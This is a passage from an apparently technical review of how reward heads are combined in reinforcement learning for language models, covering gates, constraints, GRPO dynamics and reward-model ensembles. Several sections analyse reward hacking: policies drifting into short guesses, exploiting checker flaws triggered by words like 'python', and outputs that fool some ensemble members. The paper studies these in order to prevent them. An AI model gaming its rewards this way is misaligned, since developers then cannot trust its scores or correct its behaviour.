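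Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. It finds the most important head still below its threshold and follows that head's gradient, the direction of change that raises its score fastest. If the step would lower a more important head that has already met its threshold, the method adjusts the direction to prevent that. In a maze where reaching the goal had top priority, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles had top priority, 7 of 10 did. The original failure probably matters less for a language model that gets a single score for each finished response, because the threshold can apply to the whole response. The failure could return for agents that collect rewards over many steps.

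Under any lexicographic rule, an error in the top head can override every head below it. Ranking correctness above tone stops the policy from trading correctness for an easy tone score, but it also lets a flaw in the correctness head outweigh any loss of tone. If that head overrates confident phrasing by 0.01, a policy trained under a strict ordering will accept any loss on the lower heads to gain the 0.01, whereas a sum would weigh that gain against the losses. A threshold on the top head removes the pressure to raise its score further once the policy reaches it, but inflated scores count toward reaching it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) write in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people would never trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

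### Gates

A gate pays the main reward always and the auxiliary reward only when the main reward reaches a threshold $t$:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{main}} + r_{\text{aux}} & \text{if } r_{\text{main}} \ge t, \\ r_{\text{main}} & \text{if } r_{\text{main}} < t. \end{cases}$$

A gated brevity reward, for example, credits a short answer only if it is correct. In the mathematics run that Yuan and colleagues describe, a wrong answer with perfect format and length scored 2. Gating the format and length rewards on accuracy would have reduced that score to 0.

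If the main reward is pass-or-fail and the auxiliary reward is never negative, a gate and a lexicographic ordering both rank correct answers by auxiliary score and place them all above wrong ones. The two rules differ in how they treat wrong answers and continuous main scores. The table compares pairs of responses, written as (main, auxiliary), with a threshold of 0.5.

| Pair | Gate | Strict ordering | Ordering with threshold |
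|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.1) | tie | first | first |
| (0.9, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.8) | second | first | second |
| (0.9, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.6) | first | first | second |

In the first pair, both responses fail. The gate gives no reward for the auxiliary score, but either ordering uses that score to break the tie. An ordering can therefore keep training the policy on a secondary goal after it has failed at the main one. Skalse and colleagues saw this in a driving simulation where avoiding collisions came first and reaching the destination second. Every algorithm collided about as often as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach the destination more often. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, but when the priority is safety, it may be better to learn nothing than to learn to complete the task unsafely. The drawback of a gate is that it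 gives no auxiliary signal on prompts where every response fails.

Above the threshold, a gate is an ordinary sum, so the auxiliary score can make up for a lower main score, as in the second pair. Improvements in the main score still raise the total under a gate but have no effect in an ordering with a threshold, so the two rules rank the third pair differently.

A gate also makes the reward jump at the threshold. A response with an auxiliary score of 0.9 earns 0.49 if its main score is 0.49, and 1.40 if its main score is 0.50, so inflating the main score by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.91. If a learned head controls the gate, the policy gains most from fooling that head on answers just below the threshold. The auxiliary score must also not be negative, or passing the gate can lower the reward. With an auxiliary score of −0.3, a response that just passes earns 0.2, less than one that just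 fails.

### Constraints and the Lagrangian

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, sets out the standard formulation of a constrained problem. A *Markov decision process* describes a series of choices through its states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the next state, and a reward for each action. A *constrained* one has several rewards, and the problem is

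$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge c_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The usual solution folds the floors $c_i$ into the objective. Give each floor a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and define the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_i(\pi) - c_i\big).$$

Imagine an opponent who picks the multipliers to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy violates a floor, the term in brackets is negative and the opponent can drive $L$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda_i$. If the policy meets every floor, the opponent does best to make all the extra terms zero, which leaves $J_0$. So the policy that maximises $L$ against this opponent solves the original problem. For fixed multipliers, $L$ is a weighted sum of the heads minus a constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. Training alternates between improving the policy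 and updating each multiplier with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(J_i(\pi) - c_i)\big\}.$$

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a small example in which the policy has two possible responses. The first earns a main reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second earns 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least 0, so the policy may give the first response at most 30% of the time.

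Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.6$ and the policy gives each response half the time. Average safety is −0.2, so the multiplier rises to $0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 1.02$. Before this update, the first response earned more under the combined reward (0.37 against 0.27), but now it earns slightly less (0.286 against 0.306). If the policy then gives the first response only 20% of the time, average safety becomes 0.1 and the multiplier falls to $1.02 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.96$, so the first response again earns more.

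A floor's multiplier falls toward zero while the score stays above the floor. A ceiling is a floor on the negated score, so its multiplier acts as a negative weight and pushes the score down when it exceeds the ceiling. An equality target combines a floor and a ceiling, and the resulting weight can have either sign. A floor keeps the policy from neglecting a head, but inflated scores can satisfy it. A ceiling limits how far the policy can inflate a head on average. An equality target does both, but it also penalises genuine improvements beyond the target.

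In the two-response example, a policy can meet the safety floor exactly while 30% of its responses score −0.7. The average is also taken over prompts, so if 90% of prompts are harmless and score 1, a policy that scores 0 on every risky prompt still averages 0.9. A separate floor for risky prompts would fix that case, but the policy could still answer some risky prompts badly.

A stricter approach requires the limit to hold every time. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this by adding a running safety budget to the state and setting the reward to minus infinity once the policy exceeds that budget. Many good outcomes then can't offset a bad one, but false alarms from a safety head would also penalize good behavior.

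### Oscillating multipliers

In the worked example, the multiplier rose past its correct value of 1 and then fell back below it. The policy and the multiplier are each updated in response to the other's latest value, so both tend to overshoot. In the simplest case, one number, $x$, is updated to raise the product $xy$, and another, $y$, is updated to lower it. The solution is (0, 0). With step size $\alpha$, simultaneous updates give $x + \alpha y$ and $y - \alpha x$. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1 + \alpha^2$, so the pair spirals outward however small the step is.

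The average of the policies across all updates can still converge. But developers deploy the final policy, so Li, Ju and Shroff look for guarantees about the *last iterate*, the policy at the end of training.

The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates also matters. Szepesvári simulated a two-action problem similar to the one above, without a KL penalty. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. When the policy changed more slowly, it settled on the right mixture. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one.

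Li, Ju and Shroff instead use *optimistic* updates, which use a forecast of the other side's next move. In their experiments, the multiplier's update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which assumes the latest change will continue. The multiplier then starts to fall before the policy has overcorrected.

The paper's main theorem concerns the policy's distance from the constrained optimum, measured as the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one, plus the squared error in the multipliers. Under optimistic updates, an upper bound on this distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes a KL penalty, bounded rewards, suitable step sizes, a starting model that gives every response some probability, and at least one policy that exceeds every floor. It also assumes that the updates are exact and can set the probability of every response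 separately. For a neural network, the paper proves only that the policy approaches a region around the optimum whose size depends on the errors in each update.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness with a safety floor, deliberately using step sizes large enough to destabilise the plain method. The optimistic version met the floor and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. However, the test can't reveal exploitation, because the same reward models were used for training and evaluation. The theorem has the same limit because it concerns steady convergence to the best policy according to the learned heads, and a flawed head may rate that policy too highly.

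### Can one reward function replace these rules?

If a single reward function could express these rules, developers could use standard training methods without multipliers or special algorithms. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly when this is true.

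Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, answer the question for rules that compare policies by their average scores. They ask for a reward that depends only on the current state and action and ranks all policies as the rule does. If such a reward exists, they prove, some weighted sum of the heads also works. This excludes the three main alternatives in all but degenerate cases:

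- A lexicographic ordering has no equivalent reward if at least two heads genuinely matter, meaning that neither is constant and they rank policies neither identically nor in exactly opposite ways.
- A minimum has one only if the same head is lowest under every policy.
- A floor on one head has one only if that head ranks policies just as the main reward does, or if the floor never separates policies, because none exceeds it or all meet it.

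*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a reward that stays fixed over time can't express a broader class of problems that includes constrained ones.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace the failures to the axioms of expected utility theory. One axiom, *Continuity*, requires that when a middling option lies between a good one and a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad is as attractive as the middling option. A strict safety priority violates this when the bad option is unsafe and the other two are safe. Any chance of the unsafe outcome makes the gamble worse than the middling option, and with no such chance the gamble is better, so the two are never equal.

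Constraints also violate *Independence*, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference. Suppose average safety must be at least 0.5. Policy A averages 1 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, and policy B averages 0.5 and 0.6. B is preferred because A misses the safety floor. Suppose each is then mixed equally with a useless but perfectly safe policy, which averages 0 and 1. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, and the mixture with B averages 0.25 and 0.8. Both meet the floor, so the mixture with A is preferred because it is more helpful. An average constraint lets safe behavior on some prompts offset unsafe behavior on others.

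As a result, the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. A lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy if it discounts later rewards.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. A weaker standard would only require the reward to make one chosen policy optimal, and every policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past has a reward that does this. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that training on complex tasks rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

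Maximising a weighted sum may not solve a constrained problem, even with the correct multipliers. Szepesvári explains that the constrained optimum is one of the policies that maximise the sum with those multipliers. But some deterministic policy always achieves the same maximum, and it may violate the constraint.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer locations and otherwise as much as possible at the one between them. No fixed weights guarantee a policy that does this. If one outer location has the highest reward, the agent stays there, and if all three have the same reward, every policy scores the same. They instead give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them after training, so the agent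 switches between behaviors and meets the constraints over time. A language model that worked this way would need a running record of its earlier responses.

These impossibility results don't apply to rules that score each response separately. A gate or a minimum over one response's scores yields a single number, which is an ordinary reward. A strict priority ordering of continuous scores is an exception because no single number can reproduce it, as Shakerinava and colleagues note.

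The KL penalty also makes constraints easier to express. In the two-response example, a multiplier of 1 gives both responses a combined reward of 0.3, so the reward alone doesn't favor any mixture. Li, Ju and Shroff's starting model gives the first response 30% of the time, and the penalty makes that mixture the single best policy, which matches the constrained optimum. If training can set every response's probability freely, a weighted sum with a KL penalty and the right fixed weights has the same optimum as the constrained problem. Those weights depend on the heads, the floors and the starting model, and the multiplier updates are a way to find them. But once the weights settle, the rule has the same weakness as any other weighted sum.

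## Why training drifts toward the easiest reward

A rule's ranking of policies doesn't determine how training moves between them, or whether a policy that goes wrong can recover. Li and colleagues study this with a model small enough to solve exactly. It has one prompt, two pass-or-fail heads and three actions, each of which represents a way of responding. If the main head scores correctness and the auxiliary head scores brevity, the actions are:

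- *Guessing* gives a short answer with no working. It always earns the brevity reward, and it is correct with probability $\eta$.
- *Solving* works through the problem. With probability $\eta$ the result is both correct and short. Otherwise it is long, and correct with probability $\rho$.
- *Failing* earns nothing.

A high $\eta$ means one response can often earn both rewards, and a low $\rho$ means the problem is hard. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, guessing is correct 10% of the time and solving is correct $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 91\%$ of the time. The policy stores a number for each action $j$, its *logit* $\theta_j$, and picks that action with probability $\pi_j$ proportional to $e^{\theta_j}$.

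### The convergence theorem

A combination rule is *symmetric* if swapping the two scores never changes the reward. Let $f(1,0)$ be the reward when a response earns only the main reward, and so on. Li and colleagues' first theorem covers every symmetric rule, such as an equal sum, that gives a higher reward for one success than for none, and never a lower reward for two than for one. The theorem assumes that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and that GRPO runs without clipping or a KL penalty on groups of at least two responses. It also replaces each random update with its average over all the groups the policy might sample. Then the probability of guessing tends to 1 from any finite starting logits, even if the policy mostly solves at first.

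The expected rewards show why. With probability $\eta$, either action earns both rewards. The rest of the time, guessing always earns one reward, while solving earns one with probability $\rho$ and otherwise earns nothing. Guessing is therefore ahead by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big).$$

For an equal sum with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$. Solving is nine times as likely as guessing to be correct, but it earns 1.01 on average, while guessing earns 1.10.

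GRPO trains on standardised advantages instead of raw rewards, so the proof needs more than this gap:

1. Use the same random draws to decide the outcome of both actions. Guessing then earns at least as much as solving in every draw.
2. With the rest of the group fixed, a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Guessing therefore has a higher average advantage than solving, and solving has at least as high an advantage as failing.
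3. The average update changes each logit by $\alpha\,\pi_j m_j$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $m_j$ is the action's average advantage. Weighted by the actions' probabilities, the advantages sum to zero, so guessing's is positive and failing's is negative. Failing dies out.
4. Once only guessing and solving remain, guessing is above average and solving is below it, so guessing takes over.

Guessing takes over only after failing disappears, because until then solving can gain on guessing. An action's logit moves in proportion to its probability, so a common action that beats the average can grow faster than a rare one with a higher advantage. Li and colleagues computed how training changes a policy that starts out failing 50% of the time, guessing 5% and solving 45%. Solving rose at first, so a developer who checked accuracy early would have seen it improve. Guessing then displaced solving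 and reached 99% after 10,235 updates. With $\eta = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and guessing starting at 1%, the takeover took about a million updates.

### The other rules in the same model

The table lists the expected reward of each action with $\eta = 0.1$. The gate gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 more if the answer is also short.

| Rule | Guessing | Solving, $\rho = 0.9$ | Solving, $\rho = 0.05$ | Solving earns more if |
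|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.245 | never |
| Sum with correctness weighted 2 to 1 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 0.39 | $\rho > 0.5$ |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | never (always equal) |
| Gate | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.245 | $\rho > 0$ |

For a **weighted sum**, solving leads by $(1-\eta)(\rho\, w_{\text{main}} - w_{\text{aux}})$, so $w_{\text{main}}/w_{\text{aux}}$ must exceed $1/\rho$ for the lead to be positive. This threshold is about 1.1 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 20 at $\rho = 0.05$. It is exact for plain policy gradient, which raises expected reward directly, and for Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues rely on *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) for the result that exact policy gradient converges to the action with the highest expected reward.

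Under standard GRPO, a small auxiliary weight gives less protection on hard prompts. Suppose a group contains one wrong guess and seven failed attempts at solving. The rewards are $w_{\text{aux}}$ and seven zeros, so after standardisation the guess has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, whether $w_{\text{aux}}$ is 0.5 or 0.001. At $\rho = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0$, all seven attempts fail 70% of the time. Li and colleagues calculated that, for groups of eight with $\eta = 0$ and $\rho$ at 0.2 or less, the policy ended up guessing even with a weight ratio of 1,000 and a policy that initially attempted to solve 85% of the time. When $\rho$ was at least 0.75, any auxiliary weight smaller than the main one was safe. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so a single weight has to be safe for the hardest.

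Reshaping the scores doesn't help in this model. The log-sigmoid transformation maps each pass-or-fail score to one of two values. With the same settings for both heads, it produces a rescaled equal sum, and GRPO's standardisation removes the rescaling. Different reference points for the two heads only change the weights. A product with a floor is also symmetric, so the theorem applies to it. For example, if a failed head contributes 0.1 instead of 0, the rewards for no, one and two successes are 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

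The **minimum** gives a reward only when a response earns both component rewards, which happens with probability $\eta$ under either action. The theorem does not cover this rule because earning one component reward scores no higher than earning neither. Since the two actions have equal expected reward, whichever is more common at the start grows faster and comes to dominate. If $\eta = 0$, the policy learns nothing. The expected rewards are exactly equal because we assumed that both actions have the same chance of earning both component rewards. If working through a problem rarely fits within the length limit, lucky guesses will earn the minimum more often, and training will favor guessing.

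A **strict priority ordering** of policies by average correctness selects solving unless the slack is too large. At $\rho = 0.05$, the two actions differ in average correctness by only 0.045, so a slack of 0.05 keeps guessing eligible, and guessing then wins on brevity. Ordering single responses instead of policies favors solving even less reliably. Ranking the four possible profiles from 0 to 3 and using the rank as the reward gives twice the correctness score plus the brevity score, which favors solving only if $\rho$ exceeds one half.

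A **constraint** can force the policy to guess. Suppose training maximises correctness while requiring at least half of all responses to earn the brevity reward. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the policy must guess at least 44% of the time to meet this constraint, which reduces accuracy from 91% to 55%. The multiplier on brevity that balances the two actions is $\rho$, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

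The **gate** cuts the reward for guessing from 1.10 to 0.20 but leaves the reward for solving unchanged, because solving never earns the brevity reward without also being correct. Li and colleagues prove that the same average GRPO updates then converge to solving from any finite starting logits if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$. A wrong answer earns zero, the lowest reward in any group, so its advantage is never positive, even after standardisation. With the gate, training reached 99% solving in 395 updates from the same starting policy that took 10,235 updates to collapse into guessing under the equal sum.

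Training leads to solving whatever the size of the gated bonus, and also when correctness is the only reward. The model therefore shows that a gated auxiliary reward is harmless under these assumptions, but it can't show that the reward is useful, because $\eta$ is fixed and the policy cannot learn to write shorter solutions. The gate must also depend on the correctness head, because if it depended on brevity, guessing would earn 1.10 and solving 0.20.

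### Standardising each reward separately

A natural suspicion is that the easy reward wins because its scores vary more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that GRPO on a plain sum does have this problem. With uncorrelated heads and large groups, the correlation between a head's score and the advantage equals the head's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two heads have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and training almost ignores the first. MO-GRPO instead standardises each head within the group and then adds:

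$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is response $i$'s score from head $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are that head's mean and standard deviation in the group. Every uncorrelated head then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two heads. Multiplying a head's scores by a positive constant no longer changes anything.

This repairs mismatched scales, but correctness and brevity in the two-reward model already share a scale. Giving them equal influence still lets a policy replace a hard success with an easy one, and standardising them separately can even favor the easy one. Suppose a policy that usually answers correctly produces six long correct answers, one long wrong answer and one short wrong guess. Seven of the eight responses have a total reward of exactly one, so under GRPO with an equal sum they all have an advantage of 0.38.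 MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is small for brevity because only one response is short. The guess therefore gains 2.65 for brevity and loses 1.73 for being wrong, a net advantage of 0.91, while each correct answer gets 0.20.

Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, whose advantage doesn't depend only on the combined reward, so they calculated MO-GRPO's behavior instead. At $\rho = 0.9$ with groups of eight, a policy that almost always solves the problem drifts toward guessing if $\eta$ is below 0.18. At $\eta = 0.1$, guessing took over in 7,186 updates, faster than under GRPO. Above 0.18, solving earns the brevity reward often enough that a short response is less unusual, and the outcome depends on the starting policy. The threshold rises as problems get harder, reaching 0.49 at $\rho = 0.8$.

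### Why recovery is hard

Suppose the developers notice the collapse and turn off the brevity reward. Solving now gets a reward of 0.91 and guessing gets 0.10, but the policy may barely change. Mei and Osband (2026) explain why in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Under policy gradient, an action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so a good action that has become rare gains probability very slowly. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 1% probability on the best and 94% on the worst. Plain policy gradient first moved toward a suboptimal action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

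The convergence guarantee in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* also weakens as the best action becomes less likely. After $t$ updates, the shortfall from the best reward is at most $5/(t c^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. A tenfold drop in that probability makes the bound 100 times looser. If the policy can only guess or solve and the step size is 0.1, plain policy gradient on correctness alone takes roughly 6,000 updates to bring solving from one response in 1,000 back to half of responses, and about 6 million from one in a million.

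Those figures assume average updates. In actual training, a policy that attempts to solve the problem in one of every 1,000 responses includes such an attempt in only 0.8% of its groups of eight. The other groups contain only guesses. If all eight guesses are wrong, which happens 43% of the time at $\eta = 0.1$, the group provides no training signal. Otherwise, the correctness reward reinforces the lucky guesses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that GRPO can only amplify answers the policy still samples, so a policy that has lost correct answers entirely can't recover this way. In one of Li and colleagues' language-model runs, a constraint's multiplier fell to zero within about twenty updates, leaving correctness as the only reward, but the model stayed collapsed.

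Mei and Osband's alternative reduces the weight of updates from rare, bad actions, and escapes much faster. It would help only after the brevity reward is gone, because guessing is the best action under an equal sum, and a more efficient optimiser would just learn to guess sooner.

### When the drift counts as reward hacking

Li and colleagues call the drift reward hacking only if some policy with a lower combined reward has a higher true reward than the policy that maximises the combined reward. Whether the drift counts as hacking therefore depends on what the designers want. If they care only about correctness, the collapse into guessing is hacking whenever $\rho > 0$. If the true reward is itself a weighted sum, with weights $v_{\text{main}}$ and $v_{\text{aux}}$, the collapse is hacking when $\rho\, v_{\text{main}} > v_{\text{aux}}$.

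With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\rho = 0.9$, solving is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19, so the collapse is clearly harmful. At $\rho = 0.05$, solving is worth only 0.14, and guessing is the better policy because a short wrong answer wastes less of the user's time than a long wrong one. The gate would still train the policy to solve. Preventing the drift can therefore lower the true reward on prompts that the model almost never gets right, although designers who value correctness above any amount of brevity won't mind.

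### How far the model reaches

The model has a single step and pass-or-fail rewards. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* instead searched over several turns, and its reward was a sum of five parts that included graded scores and penalties. By step 1,000 its training score had reached about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent another collapse, which suggests that truncated answers were not the main cause. The pattern resembles the predicted drift, but the evidence comes from one practitioner's runs, without the repeated trials that would rule out other explanations.

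With graded rewards, a policy can trade small amounts of one score for another, so the size of each gain matters as well as its probability. Summing the scores also hides which reward a response earned, as Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove for continuous scores in *BalCapRL*. Neither change obviously removes the pull toward an easy reward, but the theorem no longer guarantees where training ends.

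Average updates seem to be a reasonable simplification. Li and colleagues simulated 300 GRPO runs with randomly sampled groups in a boundary case where guessing and solving each always earn exactly one reward, failing earns nothing, and guessing starts more common than solving. Every run moved to guessing, taking a median of 2,433 updates to reach 90%, compared with 2,416 for the average dynamics. Leaving out the KL penalty matters more. For a policy trained on the raw sum, a penalty of strength $\beta$ caps the final odds of guessing over solving at the starting odds times $e^{0.09/\beta}$. That factor is about 2.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8,100 at $\beta = 0.01$, so a moderate penalty can contain a small reward gap, but a weak one can't. The analysis also treats the actions' logits as independent, whereas in a neural network, training on one response changes the probabilities of others. Mei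 and Osband give an exact counterexample in which their own convergence result fails for this reason.

The assumption that the main reward is accurate matters most for the gate. Suppose the correctness check wrongly accepts a fraction $\varphi$ of wrong answers at random. Training on correctness alone still favors solving for any $\varphi$ below 1. With the gate, however, a wrongly accepted guess also collects the brevity bonus. If the bonus is $\lambda$ times the main reward, solving earns more only when

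$$\varphi < \frac{\rho}{\rho + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 47% at $\rho = 0.9$ but under 5% at $\rho = 0.05$. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the limit at $\rho = 0.05$ to 33%. A smaller bonus therefore leaves more room for checker errors, although its size doesn't affect where training ends up if the check is perfect. Real checkers have error rates in the range of these limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of them. At the judge's rate, a gate with $\lambda = 1$ favors guessing on any prompt where $\rho$ is below about 0.5.

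Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are worse than random ones. Rad and colleagues find that when errors are random, a single correctness reward still leads GRPO toward correct answers as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the noise mainly affects speed. But in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a flaw built into the checker and triggered by "python" made the true reward collapse to near zero, while one triggered by "Certainly" left it at a mediocre level. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 0.6% and 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. A short response that reliably triggers such a flaw would earn the gate's full reward every time, more than any real attempt to solve the problem.

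## Ensemble experiments scored by a stronger reward model

An ensemble can guard against a flawed head. Ensemble experiments test the rule of taking the lowest score where its rationale is clearest, because one member that doesn't overrate an exploit is enough to block it. Most of these experiments measure the true reward with a larger "gold" model, as Gao and colleagues did.

Coste and colleagues compared three rules: the mean of the members' scores, the minimum, and a *variance-penalised mean*, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores from their mean. The table shows the score each rule gives a response whose true quality is 1, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

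| Scores from five models | Error | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | one overrates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | one underrates | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | all overrate | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Fooling one model raises the mean but not the minimum, and it lowers the score under the variance penalty. The third row shows the drawback of caution, since a single faulty low score lowers the minimum by five points. In the last row, all three rules return the full inflated score.

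### Small reward models and noisy labels

A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues used the labels to train reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, five to an ensemble, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. Because human raters often disagree, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

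The first test picked the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules beat the average single model's final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels the gold score under the mean eventually fell, which didn't happen under the other two rules. Even so, at 12,500 samples the mean beat single models 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%, so most of the benefit came from having five models rather than from the choice of rule.

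The combining rule mattered more under PPO. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, policies trained on the minimum beat single-model policies 57.9% of the time and those trained on the variance-penalised mean did so 59.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the plain mean. Neither conservative rule eliminated overoptimization by itself, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 did so without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement.

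The mean apparently did worse because the policy found responses that only some members overrated, as in the second row of the table. With noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance among the members about 2.5-fold, while training with the variance penalty raised it by about 20%. Developers couldn't have used validation loss to pick the safest member in advance, because the model with the worst loss resisted overoptimization while some with better losses did not. Four members did about as well as five.

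### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who shifts weight toward the lowest of $k$ scores, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting reward is

$$-\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the penalty for shifting weight is too high, and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero and the penalty disappears. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so the variance-penalised mean is the special case $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

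This equivalence fails when the scores are lopsided. For the response that one model overrates, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 1.22, which is between the minimum and the mean. The variance-penalised mean gives 0, which is below every member's score, so no reweighting of the members could produce it.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, although they note that the two need not match. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. The suggestion is purely theoretical so far, and so large a $\lambda$ would probably make the policy avoid almost any output on which the reward models disagree.

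### Members with different pretraining

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this limits an ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. An ensemble could then combine five models from one pretraining run or one model from each of five runs.

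The two main tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the usual loss to give the ensemble members a common zero point. This term pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

The largest reward models for summarization had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8, but they often preferred different summaries. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two models from the same pretraining run agreed 57% of the time, and two from different runs agreed 40% of the time.

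Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared more errors. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models from other runs scored the same summaries 2.35, and models from the same run scored them 2.63. Sharing a pretraining run therefore reproduced about half of the 0.53-point gap between the first model and models from other runs.

The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries, or of 32 assistant replies, beat a response from the starting model. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons.

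| Reward | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Assistant, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| One pretraining run, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five runs, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five runs, median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Five runs, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five runs, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

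Varying the pretraining helped in every column. The minimum beat the mean only with the smallest models, and on the assistant task the minimum did worse than the mean of an ensemble from a single pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning revealed more exploitation. For the assistant with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of reward models from one pretraining run, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of models from five runs. Subtracting the standard deviation from the five-run mean made the drop larger, from 1.70 to 0.64.

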